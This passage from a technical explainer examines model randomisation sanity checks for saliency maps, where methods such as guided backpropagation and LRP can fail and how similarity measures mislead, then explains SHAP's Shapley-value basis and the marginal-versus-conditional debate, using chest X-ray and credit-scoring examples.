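For a small image patch y, about half of the random filters respond positively, and the ReLUs set the other responses to zero. The active filters point in many directions, but each has a positive component along y, so their average points in the direction of y.

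Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight, after setting the negative output weights to zero. The remaining weights are positive and unrelated to the filters, so the sum also points towards y. If the filter entries w and output weights V are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is

E[ReLU(V) × w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c²/2π) × y/‖y‖

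where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. The method therefore recovers the pattern of the patch, and putting all the patches back in their places gives an approximate copy of the image. The formula does not depend on which class the map is supposed to explain. The plain gradient keeps the negative output weights, which cancel the positive ones on average, so in the same random network it produces noise.

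The recovery depends on each filter covering only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough for a fairly accurate copy. A network in which every unit is connected to every pixel needs far more units. In their experiments, 70,000 such units reproduced a 64 × 64 image less clearly than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Training changes the map but does not solve the problem. Trained filters ignore many patches, especially those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The result is a clean outline of the object, which looks as though the network had found the object and discarded the background. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, Nie and colleagues found that when the convolutional layers had trained weights, the outline was almost the same whether the final layers had trained or random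 weights. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, which agrees with the later correction by Adebayo and colleagues.

They also added a disturbance too small to see to a photograph of a panda, which made VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, plain gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed much more than guided backpropagation maps did.

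### How other backpropagation rules lose the final layers

Several other methods replace the derivative with a rule of their own. Sixt and colleagues tested eight, including guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the closely related Deep Taylor decomposition. Only DeepLIFT passed without qualification. It propagates differences between the network's activations for the actual input and for a reference input. LRP's basic rule also passed, as expected, since it usually gives the same scores as gradient times input. The other versions of LRP that developers commonly use failed.

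The failures have a mathematical cause, which is easiest to see in the version of LRP that distributes relevance only along positive contributions. At each layer, this version multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and each multiplication mixes the relevance a little more evenly.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other unit in the layer below. The table shows how the relevance is distributed at each layer, moving down from two output classes, "pneumonia" and "no finding".

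| Layers passed | Map for "pneumonia" | Map for "no finding" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 4 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |
| 8 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

After eight layers, the two maps are the same to two decimal places, although they started from opposite classes. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long chain of non-negative matrices nearly always ends this way, apart from exceptions such as matrices with orthogonal columns. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, which can be written as

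C = cγᵀ, so that Cv = (γᵀv)c for any starting vector v

The same pattern c comes out at the bottom whatever relevance v enters at the top. The choice of v changes only the pattern's overall strength and sign, and rescaling the map for display removes the differences in strength.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone does not show that the effect matters in practice. In simulations with random positive matrices roughly the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns became indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow this down because each unit passes relevance only to its own neighbourhood.

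The same thing happened in real networks. Sixt and colleagues computed maps for 200 ImageNet images, once for the correct class and once for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the failing methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. In a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog". The failing methods' maps also stayed nearly the same in the model randomisation test, even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. For two of the methods, the test sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted map.

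Negative contributions can prevent this loss if they carry enough weight. LRP maps still converged under a common setting that gives them some weight. Much larger negative weights reduced the convergence in VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative contributions influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well.

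Some developers use LRP's basic rule for the final layers and a modified rule for the convolutional layers, much as the tissue-slide study did. In VGG-16, randomisation changed the maps this combination produced, but mainly by making whole areas stronger or weaker. The fine detail inside each area hardly changed. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, the combination did not solve the problem even for whole areas. Depending on the network, a pathologist could therefore have some reason to trust the region such a map highlights, but much less reason to trust the cells it picks out within it.

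Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failures went unnoticed partly because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, so nobody had to compare maps for two classes. They also say that the failures may not matter much for some uses. When LRP highlights signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, small local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan may contain no evidence for a competing class. This defence is plausible for a disease that affects the whole brain, but weaker for a chest X-ray, which can show several conditions at once.

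Researchers have not agreed on what these maps contain. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) agrees that modified backpropagation methods often give nearly identical maps after randomisation, but criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that the maps represent the input information used in the decision, not how much each input mattered. If so, the maps might still be useful, but the brightest pixel would not necessarily be the most important one.

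### Repeats on other models

The model randomisation test is now a routine check, and researchers have varied its design. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used random weights in ten randomly chosen layers. It measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged.

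The result for a method can depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues ran the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023). Guided backpropagation did well on one, EfficientDet-D0, but that network contains no ReLUs, so the method computed the plain gradient. On another, Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high. Their ranking of the networks is tentative because they judged many of the maps by eye, on only 15 images. But the point about ReLUs follows from the definition of the method, so a hospital cannot assume guided backpropagation fails or passes without knowing what kind of units its model contains.

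Methods that don't use gradients can also produce maps that look similar after the model's weights are randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated cascading randomisation on VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and included LIME and KernelSHAP, which score regions of an image by hiding them in different combinations. With all the weights random, the pixel ranking had changed considerably, but the HOG similarity was still about 0.86. Both methods divided the image into regions by colour and edges before running the model, so the same borders appeared in every map.

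## What a pass or a failure on the randomisation tests shows

The results of the randomisation tests are harder to interpret than they look. A map can stay the same for reasons other than a flaw in the explanation method, and one that changes is not necessarily accurate. Since 2018, several groups have repeated the tests under different conditions, and some methods that had failed earlier passed.

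### Keeping the signs

Whether integrated gradients pass the model randomisation test depends on how researchers compare the maps. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the method's inventors, made this objection in a 2018 note on the early version of the work by Adebayo and colleagues. They showed that the method fails the test on absolute scores but passes it on signed ones, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

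The full paper reported both comparisons, so the objection is weaker against it. But a hospital still has to decide which result applies to its own maps, and that depends on what its doctors see. If the software shows evidence for pneumonia in red and evidence against it in blue, the colours depend on the trained weights. If it shows only the size of each score, a random network would produce much the same picture, so the failure applies. The test should use the scores as the software displays them.

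### One object per image

Most images in the original tests show a single object, the one the label refers to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could make a good method fail. An untrained network may respond mainly to the digit in an MNIST image, because the image contains nothing else. Faithful maps of the untrained and trained networks would then both highlight the digit, and the method would fail because the maps matched, even though it had described both networks correctly.

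In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the model's effect on the map for an image x by averaging over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map from a model trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map from a random model, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task t.

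They then built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's map. For another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and a second to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and their maps highlighted the object each had to identify.

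Yona and Greenfeld also used photographs that each paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon. The network had to name the object from the first group. On the trained network, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. On a random network, or one with no training on this task, it highlighted both objects. Plain gradient maps behaved the same way in all these experiments, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation based on the randomisation test.

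This evidence consists mostly of example maps and covers only two methods. It also does not refute the most damaging finding about guided backpropagation, that its maps do not depend on the final layers. The networks compared could also differ in their lower layers, which do affect guided backpropagation's maps.

Averaging over tasks can also let a method pass when its map never changes on one of them. Suppose the ordinary digit task and the deletion task are equally common, and half of the images in the deletion task are intact. An intact digit then comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the deletion task with probability 1/3. If the map never changes on the ordinary task but changes a lot on the deletion task, the average effect is a third of that change, and the method passes. A hospital that uses its classifier for only one task gains nothing from the map's sensitivity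 on another.

The hospital should therefore run the test on its own task. A chest X-ray shows many structures, so it may be more like the paired photographs than an image of a single digit. Yona and Greenfeld also recommend comparing methods task by task, and they worry that the randomisation test is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### Text instead of images

A method can also fail on images and pass on text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to label sentences as positive or negative, then randomised it from the top down. The median cosine similarity between integrated gradients scores before and after was close to 0, where 1 means the scores are in the same proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. On Inception, an image classifier, the structural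 similarity (SSIM) stayed much higher. It fell by almost half when they left out the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

This multiplication has less effect on text because of how software displays the scores. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number a score, and the software adds these into one score per word, so positive and negative scores largely cancel. In an image, every pixel's score is shown.

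But part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues mainly used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, it fell to about zero for both. A spatial pattern survives in the image maps, and text has no such pattern. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' explanation that multiplying by the input leaves the image visible in the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which is easy for any developer to do.

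### Methods that fail here and do well on occlusion

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse on the randomisation test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but Binder and colleagues found that they did better on an occlusion test. Occlusion tests hide the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure how far the model's output falls. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. The output fell much more when the patches were chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient methods.

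This disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is imperfect, because blurring patches makes images unnatural and hiding them in other ways gives different results. A method could also do well on occlusion by finding the object's edges, regardless of how the final layers use them. The disagreement still needs an explanation, and Binder and colleagues offer several.

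### Why noise gets a near-perfect score

One explanation is that the test rewards noise. For the same small window in two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a map's mean score in the window, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first factor is never larger than 1. If the maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero, and the second factor becomes

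C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

If both variances are 0.05, C₂ is 0.001 and the covariance is zero, the second factor is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. With a covariance of 0.04, it is 0.081/0.101, or about 0.80. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a random number generator that doesn't use the model gets a near-perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

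This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise. With the scaling that Binder and colleagues use, two unrelated maps whose scores average zero have a mean squared difference of 2. Plain gradients and integrated gradients scored close to 2 after randomisation. A method that responded perfectly to the weights might get the same value, so the test cannot distinguish it from one whose maps fluctuate like noise.

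Adebayo and colleagues found near-zero similarity between gradient maps and pure noise, which also shows how easy it is to get a low score.

A developer could expose a random number generator by running it twice, but a gradient map is always the same for a given network and image. A more useful control for gradients is to compare the maps of two X-rays that differ only by invisible noise. If these maps differ as much as the maps from before and after randomisation, the low similarity after randomisation is weak evidence that the maps depend on the trained weights.

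### Why strong activations survive random layers

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should therefore give this pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, they kept the lower layers and randomised the rest with five different random seeds. The LRP maps continued to ignore the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course, and they continued to mark the outline of a fish and the golfer's flagstick.

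Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives n strong activations of size 5 and n weak ones of size 1. Its new weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The total contribution L of the strong group then has a standard deviation of 5s√n, and the total contribution W of the weak group has a standard deviation of s√n. The ratio W/L follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1/5. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is

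P(W ≥ L | L > 0) = 1/2 − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.063

The weak group therefore wins about 6% of the time, and less often if the gap in activation is larger than five to one. If there are nine weak activations for every strong one, the 5 in the formula becomes 5/√9 and the probability rises to about 17%, which is how often a small bright spot on an X-ray could lose to the rest of the chest.

The theorem covers a single unit. The evidence for whole networks is the example maps and activation statistics from three trained networks. Those statistics gave fairly low probabilities.

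This is a good defence against the charge that such maps are inaccurate, because a map that barely changes may be describing the randomised network correctly. The defence is less useful to a doctor who wants to know why a network chose "pneumonia". Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that randomising just the last layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A map that hardly changes when the network can no longer classify may show which structures the lower layers detected, but it cannot show why the network chose its diagnosis.

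The theorem also applies more to the size of scores than to their signs, because random weights are as likely to make the strong group's contribution negative as positive. The theorem therefore gives less reason to excuse a method whose signed scores stay the same when the weights are randomised.

### Skip connections

Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy the input of a block of layers and add it to the block's output. If a researcher randomises one layer inside the block, the copied input still reaches later layers. Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer near the top of ResNet-34. The 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP maps barely changed.

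They approximate such a network as a sum of two parts:

f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomised weights and B is the part that bypasses them. Suppose a lung region has an attribution of 1 through A and 4 through B. If randomisation changes the 1 to −1, the total falls from 5 to 3, and the region may still be the brightest on the map. A method that produced an entirely new map would be wrong about this network.

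A researcher should therefore check how much the output changed before judging the map. Binder and colleagues suggest excluding the bypassing part, and any pixels the lower layers ignore, from the comparison, but they concede that these refinements are hard to define or need tailoring to each architecture. They still accept that explanations should respond to the model's weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affected the explanation, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

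### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues, who include two of Binder's co-authors, tried to repair the test. To deal with noise, their first revision adds small random disturbances to 50 copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. It does this before and after randomisation, then compares the two averages.

Gradient methods did worse on this version because their averaged maps stayed more similar after randomisation. The results for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore exaggerated the differences between methods, but roughly nine tenths of the largest gap remained. Averaging also changes what the researcher is testing, so a result for averaged maps may not apply if a hospital displays single, noisy ones.

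The second revision does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after every layer has random weights:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Suppose there are four bins, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 before randomisation and 0.25 each afterwards. With natural logarithms, the entropy rises 47%, from 0.94 to 1.39. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered in this way because a random network's output is more disordered.

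This test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every network and dataset. Random scores, which the researchers included as a control, usually did worse than on the original test, but in some settings they still ranked narrowly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Entropy also has a limitation, because a histogram contains no information about location. If randomisation moved every score from the left lung to the right, the histogram and its entropy would stay the same. The entropy test therefore avoids one problem with SSIM but can't detect changes in location, which matter to a radiologist.

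Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the three tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after a trivial disturbance and different results after a severe one. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, at least one revision scored higher than the original, but the improvement was small. The average scores were 0.61 for the original, 0.62 for the smoothed test and 0.65 for the entropy test, where 1 is a perfect score.

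They also tried randomising from the bottom up, starting with the layers nearest the image. Accuracy collapsed just as quickly as in the top-down order, but the maps changed faster. Even the maps from guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected before, now changed. Hedström and colleagues prefer this order because it disrupts more of the network's calculation. However, a method that depends on the lower layers and ignores the final ones will do well on this test, so a developer who wants to know whether a map depends on the final classification still needs to randomise from the top.

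Every method they tested changed to some extent, and so they conclude that all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

### The test in use in 2026

Researchers still run the test on new methods, and recent results depend heavily on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. One of their explanation methods, SplitLRP, applies LRP to this pair. They randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps for 566 photographs. The table gives their results for one version of SplitLRP and for integrated gradients.

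| Measure of similarity | SplitLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | 1.000 | 0.102 |
| Similarity of edge directions (HOG) | 0.997 | 0.303 |
| SSIM | 0.471 | 0.584 |

Randomisation left the SplitLRP maps unchanged when measured by rank correlation, but changed them more than the integrated gradients maps when measured by SSIM. A change in the overall strength of the scores could explain this. Multiplying every score by 2.5, for example, would keep the ranking the same but lower each factor in the SSIM formula to about 0.69, and their product to about 0.48. A doctor would see no difference, because most software rescales each map before displaying it.

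Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to the final layers. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which let signals grow so large that changes in the last layers hardly matter. One would expect a similar result from Sixt and colleagues' theorem about chains of non-negative matrices. Yet the same version of SplitLRP scored 2.29 on a removal test where higher is better, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 1.59 for random scores. Binder and colleagues found the same disagreement between occlusion and randomisation tests.

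Cosine similarity can also be misleading in the opposite direction. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer for medical images that scores each patch and averages the scores to get its output. The displayed map shows the patch scores after they are converted into positive numbers that add up to 1. Angelakis randomised all the weights and compared the maps for 28 images, four from each of seven medical datasets, one of which contains chest X-rays. He also tested several post-hoc methods for comparison.

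| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the image | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The ranking of the patches had collapsed, and the overlap between the highest-scoring patches was close to the 0.10 expected by chance, even though the cosine similarity of 0.963 looks like a clear failure. Cosine similarity can stay high when the ranking changes if all the scores are positive and nearly equal. For example, the maps (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) rank four patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

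Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity in the table, but their top patches overlapped about twice as much as those of the model's own map. This contradicts Angelakis's description of them as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. With only 28 images, small differences between methods mean little.

Another 2026 proposal compares the calculations instead of the maps. *Playing the network backward* represents an attribution method as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike. It could help a developer who studies how a method works, but not a doctor, who sees only the map.

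### Ruling a method out, and choosing between methods

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test a bare minimum that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier chose "pneumonia" over "no finding" can reject a method whose maps stay the same when randomising the classifier's final layers changes its diagnoses. A developer who only wants to know which edges the lower layers detect could still use that method.

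A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Reversing the sign of every score from a method that passes produces a second method that responds to randomisation exactly as much. It gets the same signed rank correlation and the same SSIM, so it passes too. But it presents all the evidence for pneumonia as evidence against it, so if the original method was faithful, the reversed one is wrong about every pixel.

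A lower similarity between the original and randomised models' maps does not make one passing method better than another. The method's maps may be noisier, or the researcher may have chosen a similarity measure that reacts to overall brightness. The best randomisation score therefore gives a hospital no reason to prefer one vendor's maps to those of a competitor that also passed.

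## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing money that several people have earned together. Unlike saliency maps, which start from a model's gradient, SHAP works for models that have no gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees. Other researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to machine learning when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and introduced new ways to compute it.

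### Averaging over orders of joining

Shanklin and colleagues' earlier credit example has three factors if recent inquiries are left out. A delinquency adds 3 points to the risk score. A short history and high utilisation add 4 points together, but neither adds any alone. An applicant with all three factors therefore has 7 extra points. Shapley's rule divides these points by introducing the factors one at a time, crediting each with the resulting increase in the score, and averaging each factor's credit over every possible order.

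| Order of joining | History | Utilisation | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, utilisation, delinquency | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| History, delinquency, utilisation | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Utilisation, history, delinquency | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Utilisation, delinquency, history | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Delinquency, history, utilisation | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Delinquency, utilisation, history | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

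Whichever of history and utilisation joins later gets all 4 points. Each joins later in half of the orders, so each averages 2.

Ten features have more than 3.6 million orders. But what a feature adds depends only on which features joined before it, so the formula can group the orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all groups that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the total for group S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For history, the possible groups are the empty group, utilisation, delinquency, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding history changes their totals by 0, 4, 0 and 4, so the weighted sum is again 2.

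The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if a total is the sum of two others, a feature's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of conditions. One is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that symmetry does not follow from their other conditions, although Lundberg and Lee thought it did. A method that always uses the order in the table's first row meets all of their conditions, yet gives history 0 and utilisation 4. The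 equal division of the 4 points, with 2 for each factor, therefore comes from the symmetry axiom and not from the credit model.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 otherwise. The participants' answers matched SHAP values much better than those of two rival methods. This shows that people find SHAP's division natural, which makes it plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but it isn't evidence that SHAP is faithful to a complicated model.

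### When a feature is missing

The formula needs v(S) for every group of features, including groups that leave some out, but a credit model needs a number in every field. SHAP therefore needs a value function, a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known, and there are three common choices.

The simplest fills the gaps from a single baseline b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Marginal SHAP fills them from each row z of the background data in turn and averages the outputs, ignoring whether the borrowed values fit the known ones:

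v(S) = average over z of f(x_S, z_rest)

Conditional SHAP averages over only those cases that agree with the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

A single baseline is easy to understand but hard to choose, as it is with integrated gradients. A baseline of all zeros can produce strange scores because zero is often an arbitrary point on a scale, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out.

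Marginal SHAP avoids choosing a single baseline, but its values still depend on the background data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the single-baseline values for each background row. In the credit example without delinquency, comparing the applicant with someone who has neither remaining problem gives history and utilisation 2 points each. Comparing the applicant with someone who also has high utilisation but a long history gives all 4 points to history, the only feature on which they differ. Using both people as the background data gives history 3 points and utilisation 1. All three results are calculated correctly, and they differ because each compares the applicant with different people.

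### A feature the model never reads

Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores when the features are independent. When features are related, one method can give a feature a score of zero while the other gives it a nonzero score. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that uses one feature but not an exact copy of it.

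Let x₁ be the number of missed payments in one credit bureau's file, and x₂ the number in a second bureau's file. The two are always equal. The model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂. Its average output is 2 and its output for this applicant is 4, so SHAP divides 2 points between the two features.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 |
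| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **SHAP values (x₁, x₂)** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** |

The difference comes from the third row. Marginal SHAP sets x₂ to 4 and draws x₁ from other people's files, so the average output stays at 2. Conditional SHAP averages only over people with 4 missed payments in the second file. They also have 4 in the first, so the output is 4. Each feature then adds 2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second.

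Marginal SHAP seems to give the better answer, but computing it requires running the model on people who cannot exist, such as someone with 4 missed payments in one file and 1 in the other. This does no harm if the model ignores x₂. But a model that outputs x₂ and one that outputs 2x₁ − x₂ both give the same output as the original for every real applicant. Marginal SHAP still gives them different values, (0, 2) and (4, −2), while conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for all three models.

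### Explaining the model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. These are hard to compute, so they used marginal values as an approximation, assuming that the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should use marginal values, which were introduced as an approximation, instead of the conditional values in its original definition. A model's inputs cause its output in the narrow sense that the software calculates the output from them. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what marginal SHAP does. They warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional values. In their experiments on linear models, marginal SHAP came closer than conditional SHAP to the correct attribution, which they defined as each feature's coefficient times its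 distance from the mean. That formula is itself the marginal SHAP value for a linear model, so the experiments add little independent support for their argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional SHAP can give nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use, which violates the dummy axiom as most people would understand it. The axiom still holds for the value function, but not for the model. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave all ten nonzero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a patient's sex.

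They also found that every feature gets the same score if nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values. Any one value is then enough to identify the applicant, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases. Its marginal SHAP value for sex averaged zero over the data, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both models. The zero may accurately reflect which inputs the new model uses, but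 a regulator could easily mistake it for evidence that the model's decisions had changed.

Frye and colleagues' second experiment used artificial data with 20 features. In normal cases all 20 values were close together, and in outliers the first five were far from the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed with very little noise in the data, and two thirds failed with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Marginal explanations failed partly because filling gaps with values from other cases often created new outliers. However, this standard of correctness is based on what makes a case unusual in the data, which may differ from how the model detected it.

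Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on peer-to-peer loans and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal score measures exactly how such a change affects the prediction.

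For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to use one gene from a related group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also credited genes the model left out. Conditional SHAP may not be necessary for this improvement, though, since marginal SHAP also found more of the genes when the researchers switched to a regression that spreads its weights over related genes.

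Conditional scores also depend on which features are included. If the lender removes the unused x₂ from the missed-payments example, the score of x₁ rises from 1 to 2, although the model has not changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that switching to marginal SHAP creates a different problem, because it relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

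Researchers still disagree about which version of SHAP to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, side with Janzing and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' position seems the most useful in practice. A lender explaining which entries on a form its model used should prefer marginal SHAP. An auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy for race learns more from conditional SHAP, but should not take a high score for race as proof that the model uses race as an input.

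### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It turns the Shapley formula into a linear regression. Each data point is a group S of known features, the quantity to predict is v(S), and the inputs are ones and zeros marking which features belong to the group. The regression coefficients equal the Shapley values if each group has the weight

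π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one has a weight of 0.1 and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly.

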